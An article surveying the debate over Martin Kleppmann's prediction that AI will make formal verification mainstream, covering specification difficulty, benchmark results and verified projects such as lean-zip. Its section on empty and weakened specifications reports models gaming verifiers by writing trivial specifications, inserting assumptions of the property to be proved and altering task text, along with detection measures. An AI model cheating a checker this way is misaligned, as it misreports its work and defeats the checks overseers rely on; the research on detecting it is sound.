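# Responses to Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI will make formal verification mainstream

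## What Kleppmann argued and who responded

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a specification for every possible input. Researchers have worked on it since at least the 1970s, mostly for small, critical pieces of software, while most programmers rely on testing. On 8 December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted on his blog that AI would make formal verification mainstream in software engineering. Programmers and verification specialists were still arguing about the idea a year later.

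Kleppmann is an associate professor at the University of Cambridge, where he works on security protocols and "local-first" software, which makes users less dependent on cloud services for their data. Programmers know him better for *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*, a textbook on databases and distributed systems that he and Chris Riccomini revised for its second edition (2026).

### Specification, proof assistant, proof checker

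A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. Sorting a list makes a handy example. A commenter with the handle ookdatnog wrote out a specification for it on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in the thread that evakhoury (2025) opened as *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*. It has two conditions, which must hold for every list xs:

- xs is a permutation of sort(xs), meaning that each element x of xs occurs equally often in both lists;
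- sort(xs) is in order, meaning that whenever x comes directly before y, x < y.

Both conditions are slightly wrong. The first covers only the elements of the original list, so a program that turned [3, 1] into [1, 3, 999] would pass. The second should read x ≤ y, because no program can satisfy it as written on the list [2, 2]. These slips are harmless in a quick forum comment. In a real project, anyone who attempted the proof would soon find the faulty "<", but could complete a valid proof without noticing that the program may add elements.

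A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs; Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are well-known ones. The user writes a specification in the assistant's language and then proves that the program meets it. A proof about lists typically uses induction, showing that a property holds for the empty list and that if it holds for lists of length n, it also holds for lists of length n + 1. This covers every list, whereas a test suite tries only a handful. The proof checker is the small trusted part of the assistant that accepts valid proofs and rejects others. It does this regardless of who or what wrote the proof, and Kleppmann's argument relies heavily on this fact.

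### The essay

Researchers have used these tools to verify an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a cryptographic protocol stack. Kleppmann (2025) observed in *Prediction* that engineers in industry rarely use them, even for medical devices or aircraft. He attributed this to cost, because writing proofs takes PhD-level training and enormous labour. His "wild guess" was that a few hundred people in the world know how to do it. For most systems it is therefore cheaper, on average, to live with the bugs than to prove there are none. Users bear much of the cost of bugs, which gives developers even less reason to verify their software, but Kleppmann thought verification was too expensive even for a developer who paid for every bug.

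Kleppmann reasoned that verification is worthwhile when specifying and proving a program costs less than the developer can expect to lose from the bugs the proof would rule out. Most software has not met that condition.

Kleppmann wrote that language models had become fairly good at writing proof scripts as well as ordinary code. A specialist still had to guide them, but he found it easy to imagine the process becoming fully automated "in the next few years". His evidence included a link to *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, published by Galois, a company that works on formal methods. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code, a coding agent (a language model that writes code, runs tools and revises its work from the results), could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed a human "project manager" for the formalization as a whole. This closely matches Kleppmann's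 description of 2025. Full automation was his own extrapolation, and he presented it as one.

AI also changes the other side of the inequality. If people must review everything a model writes, reviewing becomes the expensive part of programming. Kleppmann would rather have the AI prove its code correct, and if it did, he would prefer that code to handwritten code "with all its artisanal bugs". A proof that replaces human review saves the cost of that review, R, so the condition loosens to C < B + R. This part of the argument requires proofs to be cheaper than the review they replace and to cover whatever a reviewer would have looked for.

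Kleppmann counted proof writing among the best applications of language models because he thought their tendency to make things up was nearly harmless there. When a model invents a bogus proof, the checker rejects it and the agent has to try again, which takes time and computing power but lets no error through. The checker is a small program, itself verified, and he considered it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past it. He imagined that programmers would eventually state the properties they want and let an AI produce both the code and the proof. They would look at the generated code about as often as they now look at the machine code that a compiler produces.

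### The seL4 figures

Kleppmann's one worked example of the effort verification takes is seL4, a microkernel (the minimal core of an operating system) whose developers completed its correctness proof in 2009. He said it had 8,700 lines of C and that the proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years, or 23 lines of proof and half a person-day per line of code. Both ratios are correct, since 200,000 / 8,700 is 22.99, and 20 years of about 220 working days make 4,400 days, or 0.51 per line.

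Other writers quote 25 person-years for the same project. That number appears in *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, and covers design, documentation, implementation and verification. In 2009 the team put the proof alone at about 20 person-years, the figure Kleppmann uses. About 9 of those went into research, proof tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and 11 into seL4 itself. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years.

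| What the figure counts | Person-years | Person-days per line of C |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel and proof together | 25 | 0.63 |
| The proof, including tools and research | 20 | 0.51 |
| Proof work specific to seL4 | 11 | 0.28 |
| Estimate for a similar proof of a new kernel | 6 | 0.15 |

Half a day per line was the effort required to verify a kernel for the first time, and the team estimated that a second would have taken less than a third of that. However, the proof covered only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, which raises the ratio to about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The figures also leave out maintenance. The developers added a simple system call in a day and adjusted the proof in less than a week, but re-verifying another change, to less than 5% of the code, took them about a person-year.

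None of this weakens Kleppmann's point, which depends only on the order of magnitude. That order of magnitude has since changed, judging by Smith (2026), who reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the company Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

### Two concessions and two updates

Kleppmann conceded that software could still have bugs once machines write the proofs, because the difficulty would move to making sure that the specification captures the properties people care about. Reading and writing formal specifications would still take expertise. He nevertheless called this progress, because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. The seL4 project supports that comparison, at least for kernels. Its developers spent about four person-months on the top-level specification and 20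 person-years on the proof, although the first stage of proving led them to make some 300 changes to the specification. Kleppmann also suggested that AI could translate between formal and natural language. He called the risk of losing subtleties in translation "manageable" but did not explain how.

Kleppmann's other concession came in his closing sentence, where he said he suspected that the limiting factor would soon be culture rather than technology, because people would first have to realise that formal methods had become practical.

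A later copy of Kleppmann's *Prediction* has two updates at the end. The first cites a September 2025 paper that coined the term "vericoding" for having a language model write code together with a machine-checked proof that the code meets a specification. The paper also gives benchmark results in several languages. In the second update, Kleppmann passed on reports that Harmonic's Aristotle, Logical Intelligence and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 were getting "pretty good" at writing Lean proofs. The paper bears directly on his forecast, but the reports are weaker support because he had them second-hand and Lean proofs can be about pure mathematics as easily as software.

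### How the prediction spread

Kleppmann announced the post to his newsletter subscribers in an email, *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, and invited comments on the social network Bluesky. The email includes his three reasons (proofs will be cheap, proved code will not need manual review, and proof checkers reject invalid proofs) but omits both concessions. He writes that one can use proved code "without having to even look at it" and does not mention specifications.

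The programmer Simon Willison linked to the essay the next day in a post with the same title, *Prediction* (Willison, 2025). He agreed that AI-generated code could benefit enormously from stronger verification, and added that language models make notoriously difficult verification systems easier to use. He cited a March 2025 JetBrains Research study that had found promising results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Dafny, Nagini and Verus, none of which Kleppmann had named. These tools are easier to use than a proof assistant because the programmer annotates the code and an automatic solver attempts the proof. The day after Willison's post, the conference-video site Conffab ran a short, friendly notice, *Prediction* (2025), whose author remembered formal verification from a computer science degree in the 1980s and thought a renaissance possible.

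Benjamin Congdon published a longer reply on 12 December. He accepted the economic argument that the cost of writing code was falling faster than the cost of reviewing and maintaining it, and agreed that something systematic had to fill the gap. He was more interested in whole systems than in single functions, and thought people cannot reason well about whole systems at the level of code. He imagined deriving several models from an English description, using TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave. Engineers would use the models to find the components that the system's correctness depends on. Only the most critical of those would get a proof in a tool like Rocq, and a language model would audit the rest.

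Congdon worried about the shortage of experts. He cited Kleppmann's figure of a few hundred proof writers alongside a quip by Hillel Wayne, a consultant and teacher of formal methods, that the world's TLA+ experts would probably fit in a large school bus. Kleppmann treats the shortage as an obstacle that AI removes. Congdon thought it would return at the next step, because someone who does not know the proof system cannot find the flaws in a formal specification that an AI wrote. He wanted undergraduate courses to teach the subject. His reading of the shortage seems sharper, since automating proof writing still leaves a need for people who can judge what the proofs are about.

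The essay reached its largest audience on 16 December, when evakhoury submitted it to Hacker News. After seven hours it had 434 points and 210 comments, according to frontpage, an app for reading the site; a later copy of the thread has 827 points and 434 comments. The tone was argumentative and often dismissive. "No it won't," wrote bgwalter, who wondered whether the article was about getting funding. AgentOrange1234, who claimed decades of experience with many provers, opened with "Hard disagree." Others were enthusiastic. infruset, who had done a PhD using Coq, said work that once took six months now took between a few hours and a few days, and dkga, an economist, agreed with Kleppmann completely. Much of the discussion drifted to whether strict type systems make programmers more productive and, for a while, to how Google hires.

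On 18 December mdnahas, who wrote a tutorial on Rocq, joined evakhoury's thread and expressed surprise at the negativity. Everyone wants code without bugs, mdnahas wrote, and proofs eliminate whole classes of them. Proofs would also, mdnahas added, let language models build the parts of a program separately, with a guarantee that the parts fit together. Many of the critics were objecting to the word "mainstream", and few thought verification worthless. A commenter called inimino, for example, expected AI to spread formal methods in safety-critical systems but thought they suited probably under 1% of software.

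The thread is more useful as a collection of arguments than as a survey of opinion. Its points count upvotes for the link, which don't show whether voters agreed with the prediction. The commenters were self-selected, and most used handles that leave their expertise unconfirmed. The three main arguments are that specifications are the hard part, that AI cannot yet prove real software correct, and that companies have little reason to adopt verification.

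Bloggers continued to discuss the essay in the new year. Brendon Kay wrote in *Hopefully, a Shift Towards Correct Software* (2026) that he took up Lean because of it. He found language models very helpful while learning, since feedback from Lean's strict compiler corrected their mistakes and helped them reach a working proof. He added that much of the difficulty still lay in modelling the system, which he called more an art than a science.

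Kleppmann returned to the subject in 2026, in an interview about the new edition of his book, and made a milder claim. He said verification "could become more important" and hoped that language models would open it to people who had found it too hard and too expensive. He focused on high-stakes code, where one mistake corrupts data or opens a security hole. He had never used formal verification during his years in industry because it took too long. He advised newcomers to begin with model checking, which automatically searches the states of a system's model for a violation of a property, and to leave proof assistants for later.

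By then, people were discussing the prediction without naming Kleppmann. The Pragmatic Engineer podcast called it a "popular theory" when introducing an episode with Hillel Wayne. In November 2026, the software-testing researcher Alperen Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the prediction had come true, but that hearing someone call a system formally verified still did not make him confident that it was correct.

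## The objection that specifications are the hard part

Kleppmann expected the difficulty of verification to move from writing proofs to writing specifications. Many who replied to him in December 2025 thought specifications had always been the hard part, so making proofs easier would change little. They gave three reasons, which have different answers but often appeared in the same comment: nobody has decided what the software should do, a formal specification may not match what people decided, and the decisions change too fast for anyone to keep a specification up to date.

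### Nobody has decided what the software should do

In evakhoury's thread, alexgotoi complained that the prediction "skips over the one step the industry still refuses to do", which is to decide what a program is for, and blamed culture and incentives. fsloth, after 20 years in software, thought discipline had little to do with it, because people find out what most programs should be by building them. fsloth suggested that Donald Knuth could plan the typesetting system TeX in advance only because he had 500 years of book printing to draw on. Similarly, jameslk argued that developers gave up long specifications because the writers had often misunderstood the users, or the users had not known what they wanted. Developers moved from "waterfall" projects, which settle everything before coding starts, to "agile" ones, which show users a new version every few weeks.

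MobiusHorizons said that nobody specifies certain cases, so the code does whatever was easiest to write, and people call the result a bug only once they run into it. An AI could specify every case, but the human reviewer would skim the specification, approve it and have second thoughts when they saw the program run. svat proposed having the AI look for unspecified cases and ask a person what should happen in each. That would make people think about more cases than they do now, but it wouldn't help the users fsloth described, who can't answer until they have tried the product.

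Most of this is also true of ordinary programming. A team that has not decided what it wants cannot write good tests or a good prompt either. Unverified code still runs, though, and handles the undecided cases by accident, whereas a complete formal specification forces someone to decide them. But specifications can be partial. As eru pointed out, a program can have several partial specifications at once, for instance that every request finishes in finite time and that no user withdraws more than they deposited. A team can write these without first settling the rest of the business logic. It can also write a rule such as svat's example, "this program should not crash on any input", without consulting the client.

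### A specification that does not match the requirements

TimTheTinker argued that the bottleneck was translating people's needs into a specification, and thought this would always take skilled humans. Proving that code meets its specification does not help with that step. In evakhoury's thread, joegibbs added that one could easily verify an application that is "completely buggy" and makes no sense. joegibbs also argued that moving the challenge to the specification would not help, because fewer people can read a formal specification than can write the code.

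In evakhoury's thread, AgentOrange1234, the veteran of many provers who opened with "Hard disagree", explained why by describing a day spent trying to program a limiter, a simple audio tool, with help from ChatGPT. ChatGPT had far more knowledge of audio, but working out "real specifications of interesting properties" with it was "incredibly tedious", partly because AgentOrange1234 often lacked the words for what to ask. This is only one person's day with one model, but it suggests that long experience of proving things doesn't help much in deciding what to prove in an unfamiliar field.

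The sorting specification that ookdatnog posted in evakhoury's thread is a small case of a mismatch, with its strict "<" and its counting condition that overlooks added elements. Writing ys for the output of sort(xs), the corrected version is:

- for every value v, occurrences(v, xs) = occurrences(v, ys);
- whenever x comes directly before y in ys, x ≤ y.

A value that occurs zero times in the input must now occur zero times in the output.

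*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formal specification sound if it admits only behaviour the user intends, and complete if it admits all such behaviour. The strict "<" made ookdatnog's version incomplete, and the counting condition made it unsound. A proof attempt tends to reveal incompleteness, because the specification rejects correct programs, but unsoundness stays hidden because correct programs still pass. No tool can automatically check that a specification matches the user's intention, since only the user knows what that is.

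It is easy to leave a requirement out of a specification. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on under-specified software, recommends property-based testing and gives the example of a sorting test that checks only that the output is in order. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) warn about the same omission, because a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list would pass.

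The specification also has to be easier to read than the code if people are to read it instead. ookdatnog noted that two lines of logic can specify sorting, which is far simpler than the sorting routines in standard libraries but about as simple as a basic bubble sort. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that the formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program. In those cases, Kleppmann's approach would not reduce the work of code review.

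### Requirements that keep changing

Analemma_ held that verification needs requirements "fixed in stone", and expected people to request changes more often once they know AI can produce software quickly. socketcluster described projects whose specifications run to 100 pages, leave things out and change halfway through. After an expensive proof, socketcluster said, the client turns out to want something else, and the rewrite invalidates the proof "from the beginning".

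dbdr replied that this depends on speed. If getting from a specification to a proved program takes a year, and then a misunderstanding comes to light, the process is broken. If it takes a day or a week, the proved program becomes a way of discovering the misunderstanding. This is the best answer anyone gave to the complaint about change, and it partly answers jameslk as well, since it would let verification fit into agile development. It does assume that a machine can redo the proofs. The person-year that the seL4 team spent re-verifying one small change is the kind of burden socketcluster had in mind.

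In the thread, marcosdumay suggested that even a basic web application has rules worth proving, such as "an anonymous user must never edit any data, except for the create account form". Maxion then imagined how that rule might change over the following months.

| Stage | Where anonymous users may change data | Does code that obeyed the previous rule still obey? |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | Account form | |
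| First change | Also the feedback form | Yes |
| A week later | Also the error form, after one type of error | Yes |
| Christmas | Also the order form, for visitors from a promotional link, who may no longer use the feedback form | Not necessarily |

rmah added cookie preferences, a light or dark theme, sales promotions, reseller partners and demos. marcosdumay was unmoved: it was still a small rule, "with plenty of value", and nowhere near the size of the access control for the whole site.

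marcosdumay has the better of this exchange. The early exceptions only permit more, so the old code still complies and only the new form needs checking. The Christmas exception also takes a permission away. A feedback form that was open to everybody now breaks the rule, and a proof attempt would fail at exactly that point, where a busy developer might well have forgotten that the two forms had anything to do with each other. Maxion's story does show a danger, though. If whoever updates the rule forgets to withdraw the feedback form from the Christmas visitors, the proof will succeed and the site will be wrong. The rule also only forbids things. A site that refused every change by an anonymous user would satisfy all four versions, and nobody could open an account.

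### Does the objection refute the prediction?

fulafel answered alexgotoi by quoting Kleppmann's own concession. So the dispute is about how much verification is still worth once one grants the point. If people have not decided what they want, there are fewer bugs for a proof to rule out. A specification that may be wrong needs a careful reader, which uses up some of the saving on code review, and every change in the requirements brings part of the cost back. All three make verification less attractive, but by very different amounts for different software.

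lawrpaulson expected verification to spread from the bottom up, starting with algorithms and infrastructure, and contrasted these with application software and its "changing and vague requirements". fulafel thought that general security properties might be reusable from one project to the next. On this view the objection does defeat one picture in Kleppmann's essay, that of people declaring what they want and then ignoring the code, for most business applications. It leaves room for complete specifications of libraries and protocols, and for a few short rules like marcosdumay's inside programs that nobody verifies as a whole. Verification in that second form could become very common. Whoever counts it as mainstream should read the objection as a limit on the prediction and not as a refutation.

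### How well models write specifications

Kleppmann also suggested that AI could help to translate between natural and formal language, and in 2026 several groups measured how well it does.

One of the older tests is CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems in Lean. A model reads an English description, writes a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a human-written one. It then writes a program and proves the program correct. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed 1 of the 161 problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that the best of three newer coding agents completed 59.

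The researchers also examined the failures and concluded that 80 of the 161 human references were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the three models, matched the reference on only 41.6% of the problems, but over three rounds of prompting it produced a defensible reading of the English on 98.8%. The higher figure is less certain because the agents themselves judged what was defensible, although the researchers inspected Claude's work.

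Fifteen of the faulty references had the same error, "P and Q" where the author needed "if P then Q". Suppose a specification should state that if a list is non-empty, the result is its largest element. With "and", it requires the list to be non-empty, so no program can satisfy it when the input is empty. Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty references. On most of the others, the agents proved a program correct against the wrong specification, which Claude did 34 times. ookdatnog's counting condition was evidently not an isolated case. The audit also weakens the idea that specifications are safe as long as people write them.

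Competition programming gives a harsher test, because contestants write inputs designed to break each other's programs. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used such inputs to check specifications of 581 problems, with the specifications written for Verus, a verifier for Rust. On a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. The best open model got about a quarter right. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% if the researchers had tested only whether its specifications accept valid inputs and correct answers. The difference comes from specifications that also accepted invalid inputs or wrong answers.

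Agarwal and colleagues then examined 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had misspecified and found that it had solved 153 of them in ordinary Python. A model can evidently solve a problem and still fail to specify it correctly. GPT-5.3-Codex was also an unreliable reviewer of its own work, approving 49 of the 191 faulty specifications it was asked to judge.

*AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) compared newer models on two sets of problems in Lean. One was its own set of 300 exercises from the interview-practice site LeetCode, and the other was VERINA, which has 189 problems. The table gives the percentage each model got right at the first attempt.

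| Model | LeetCode: specification | LeetCode: program | VERINA: specification | VERINA: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7 | 93.0 | 77.8 | 57.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8 | 80.0 | 42.1 | 16.3 |

For language models, specifications are much harder than programs on the LeetCode problems, as the objectors would expect, but programs are harder on VERINA, so specifications are not always the hard part. Part of the reason for the difference may be that the LeetCode test also requires an executable version of each specification.

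Two other results from Wang and colleagues suggest that the scores can rise quickly. When they added test cases to the VERINA prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 42.1% to 85.1%. A few examples apparently clarified much of what the English had left ambiguous, which supports svat's idea of asking people about particular cases. A small open model they trained to write specifications rose from 4.5% to 65.7% on the LeetCode set, ahead of every larger model they tested.

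Human review was still necessary. All 300 LeetCode problems had passed automatic tests and AI judges, but an expert reviewer found errors in 21. Proving the programs correct afterwards revealed one more. Reviewers also checked a sample of 100 specifications that the trained models had written and the tests had accepted. They confirmed 90, and the errors in the other ten all concerned which inputs count as valid.

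Results are much worse for whole systems, the level that interested Congdon. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to turn English descriptions into TLA+ and used a model checker to test whether the specifications had the right properties. The strongest model succeeded 16% of the time, or 26% when told which names to use.

Translating formal specifications back into plain English may help. In the claimcheck tool, one model does this without access to the original requirement, and a second model compares its translation with the requirement. Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requirement and specification, some faithful and some not. Averaged over both kinds, it judged 88–93% correctly, depending on the formal language, compared with 80–84% when the same judge was given the requirement and the specification together. A stronger judge, Gemini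 3.7 Flash, reached 91–95% without the translation step. Kleppmann called the risk of losing subtleties in translation "manageable", which now seems fair for single short specifications, the only kind tested.

### Empty and weakened specifications

brookman64k asked what would stop a model from producing a nice-looking proof of something like "1=1". Researchers who train models to write verified code have to deal with this problem, because a model that earns a reward whenever verification succeeds has an easy way to earn it. *SpecRL* (2026) describes the trap. A specification that promises only "true", or that declares every input invalid, always verifies, so it can outscore a serious attempt that fails. The training method therefore gives such specifications no reward.

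*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports similar behavior in a model, which it calls "specification hacking". Some of the training tasks had very weak specifications, and the model learned to satisfy them with programs that returned a constant or did nothing. In other tasks, its programs called a helper function that already contained the answer. The verifier correctly accepted these programs because they met the specifications it was given.

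Models also tamper with the task. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) shows a proof in which a model told Verus to assume the property it was supposed to prove. The paper calls such additions a common pattern of cheating, and its software compares the program before and after the model's edits to find new assumptions and altered specifications. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for verified software repositories, grades an agent's work only after restoring the original text outside the parts the agent may edit.

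Kleppmann argues that invented proofs do little harm because the checker rejects them, but this holds only if the agent cannot change what it has to prove. Locking the specification prevents such changes with little downside, though it doesn't help if the specification was too weak from the start. Amster and colleagues point to AlphaVerus, an earlier system that tries to satisfy each specification with a trivial program and treats success as a warning that the specification is too weak. A program that always returns an empty list would have exposed the sorting test that checks only order, but exposing ookdatnog's version requires a program that adds an element.

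## The objection that AI cannot yet prove real software correct

Even with a perfect specification, someone or something still has to write the proof. Commenters in evakhoury's thread disagreed widely about how soon AI could do this without an expert's help.

| Who | Forecast or report, December 2025 | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Kleppmann | Full automation within a few years | Extrapolation from recent progress |
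| bgwalter | AI will fail at the termination proof of a moderately complex function | None given |
| lawrpaulson | Language models will not contribute much soon | Too little material available |
| infruset | Six months of doctoral work in Coq now takes hours or days in Lean | Own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |

A termination proof shows that a function always finishes. Proof assistants usually require one before they accept a recursive function, because a function that never returns could make false statements provable. Termination is easy to prove for Euclid's greatest common divisor algorithm, which replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a mod b) until b is 0. The remainder is always smaller than b, so this cannot go on forever. For harder functions, someone has to find a quantity that shrinks at every step, and bgwalter expected AI to get stuck there, before it began the actual proof.

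The handle lawrpaulson matches the name of Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, though nobody in evakhoury's thread confirmed that the commenter was him. The report from infruset is first-hand, but infruset had a doctorate's worth of practice, was still experimenting, and had no colleagues writing Lean.

### Would such an AI still need people?

pron, who mentioned many years of formal verification work, thought Kleppmann's extrapolation proved too much. Verifying a large program is one of the hardest jobs in software. pron even considered it harder than building a proof assistant. An AI that could do it should therefore manage the easier jobs too, such as gathering requirements, writing the specification and deciding how much of the program to verify. Verification as a human activity would then "go extinct" without ever having become mainstream.

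thatoneengineer replied that checking is a much nearer step. Coding agents can already fix compile errors by themselves and can sometimes fix failing tests, but people still have to catch most errors in what the program does. Formal verification turns some of those into errors that a machine reports, so the agent can keep working. Knowing what software people need is "much higher on the ladder".

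pron's argument needs the premise that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for machines as for people. thatoneengineer needs only the weaker premise that a failed proof tells an agent something useful, and that agents learn to use this before they acquire good judgement about products. The weaker premise has held up better. A checker can reject a bad proof thousands of times a day, whereas nothing comparable exists for a bad product idea. The abilities also come apart in practice: in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex solved most of the problems it had misspecified.

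pron may still be right about the long run. But Kleppmann's forecast never required people to do the verifying, and if AI later took over the specifications as well, the software would be no less verified.

### Scores on small programs

In a 2025 trial that Kleppmann cited, an engineer at Galois asked Claude Code to formalize a 2009 research paper about concurrent programs. When the engineer wrote about the trial, Galois had 2,535 lines of Lean and was halfway through the plan. The engineer thought the work had probably taken longer than it would have by hand. Claude occasionally got a concept wrong, wrote the mistake into its comments and later treated the comments as correct. Lean reported no error in these cases, and only someone experienced in theorem proving could untangle them.

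That was one person working on one project. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Kleppmann added in his first update, assembled 12,504 formal specifications and tested nine models on those that passed quality checks. Given a specification, a model had to write both the program and the proof. If the verifier rejected the result, the model saw the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in all. A script checked for known ways of cheating. *AlgoVeri* later posed 77 classical algorithms in the same three languages, with identical specifications in each.

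| Language | Bursuc and colleagues: best single model | Bursuc and colleagues: solved by any of nine | AlgoVeri: Gemini-3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 40.3% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% | 24.7% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 7.8% |

The figures in the middle column come from the paper's abstract and are well above what any one model achieved. Dafny is the easiest of the three because its solver finds many proof steps by itself. Verus programs also have to deal with machine details such as integer overflow, and in Lean the model has to construct the proof explicitly. Bursuc and colleagues suspected that training mattered too, since models had seen Lean mostly in mathematics and Verus is newer, with fewer examples. This fits lawrpaulson's complaint about the shortage of material.

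The shortage slowed progress but did not stop it. On DafnyBench, where a model only adds the annotations that let Dafny verify an existing program, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in September 2025. The gain was larger on CLEVER, the set of 161 Lean problems. The nine models tested in 2025 together solved 13 problems (8.1%) when given the specifications. In 2026 Sosso and colleagues reported that a single coding agent solved 59, even though it also had to write the specifications. Some of that improvement probably comes from giving the agent unlimited use of Lean.

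Better methods helped too. *WybeCoder* (2026) combines automatic solving with step-by-step Lean proofs, which raised scores on the VERINA problems from 15% to 55% on a small budget. Small models can also do some of this work. *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* translates 26 of the Dafny tasks into SPARK, a verifiable form of the language Ada. A 30-billion-parameter open model solved 25 of them on a desktop computer with one graphics card. SPARK's prover was known to handle all 26 tasks, because a solution to each had already been verified.

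None of this software is large. Tasks in the vericoding benchmark typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, and models failed more often as their solutions grew longer.

### Famous theorems

In 2026 AI produced much larger machine-checked proofs. Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, with a Lean proof that Lance Fortnow discussed in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The same month, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture along with a Lean version, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In November Lean verified OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, as Sophie Huiberts wrote in *The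 poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026).

These results make it hard to argue that proofs about software are too long or too difficult for AI. But proving a theorem is a better defined task than proving software correct. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The statement fits on one line, mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries, and it will not change.

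A theorem about a C++ program needs a mathematical definition of C++, including what happens in memory and which operations the language leaves undefined. It also needs a specification and assumptions about the operating system and libraries, and all of these can change. Code verification had far fewer benchmarks than mathematics, and no standard one for Lean or Verus, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), which notes that leading provers exceeded 90% on a standard set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

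Leo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, gave a good example of the gap in February 2026. Anthropic had used parallel agents to build a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and it could compile Linux. Could AI prove the compiler correct? "Not yet," wrote de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*

### Components, states and floating-point numbers

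QuadrupleA thought verification would miss most everyday problems because they arise between systems. A web application depends on an operating system, a database, a network, a browser and its users, and the formal language covers none of them. ScottBurson answered that detecting mismatches between systems is "pretty much the whole point", since an update that breaks an assumption would also break the proof. But that would require formalizing nearly everything, which ScottBurson expected to take something fundamentally better than today's language models.

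BobSonOfBob accepted verification for small units but said that checking all the states of a modern application would need a quantum computer. The number of states is a problem for tools that visit them one by one, since a program with ten 64-bit variables has up to 2⁶⁴⁰ states, far too many for any computer to list. A proof can cover all the states without listing them. Suppose a bank's transfers must never create or destroy money. After a transfer of m from an account holding a to one holding b, the two accounts together hold (a − m) + (b + m) = a + b, so the bank's total is unchanged for any amounts and any number of accounts. If every operation preserves the total, so does every sequence of operations. The hard part is finding a property that is strong enough to be useful and that every step preserves, especially when several processes run at once.

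hwayne, presumably Hillel Wayne, warned that none of the available TLA+ tools can check specifications with floating-point numbers, the approximate decimals that most programs use. hwayne had run into this problem when a specification needed the mean of a sequence. pron objected that TLA+ can describe such a number, for instance as a pair of integers or as a real number plus an error, and that TLA+'s proof system can check theorems about it.

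The two commenters were talking about different things. TLA+ can express floating-point arithmetic, but its usual model checker cannot handle it, as pron later acknowledged for real numbers. For a programmer who wants a quick automatic check, hwayne's warning is the relevant one. If AI makes hand-guided proofs easy, pron's approach becomes more practical.

Lean (2026) identified another obstacle in slides from June. Many verifiers first turn a program and its specification into a list of logical statements to prove. According to the slides, this approach "has not scaled so far" inside the proof assistants Rocq and Lean.

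### Proofs of working software

Two months after bgwalter's forecast, AI agents translated zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean and proved the result correct. The AI had no special training in theorem proving, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented it as something nobody had expected to be possible yet. He told The Peterman Post that six months earlier he would have called it science fiction. One of the main theorems about the new program, lean-zip, is that for any data under one gibibyte,

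decompress(compress(data)) = data.

This means that decompression returns the original data and therefore finishes, which refutes bgwalter's forecast. lawrpaulson's "soon" also looks wrong.

The programmer t0yv0 (2026) pointed out that the Lean translation is verified, but people use the C library. Replacing the C version could cause problems, because the proof does not cover performance, which system software often depends on. lean-zip shows that AI can build verified software, which is easier than verifying the software people already run.

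In April, kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, described a severe test of lean-zip. kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and had it attack the program with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs. After more than 105 million runs Claude had found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find two bugs elsewhere:

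- The part that reads ZIP archives believed whatever size a file claimed to have, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program, could reserve far too little memory when a program requested an enormous amount. Every proof about a Lean program takes the runtime for granted.

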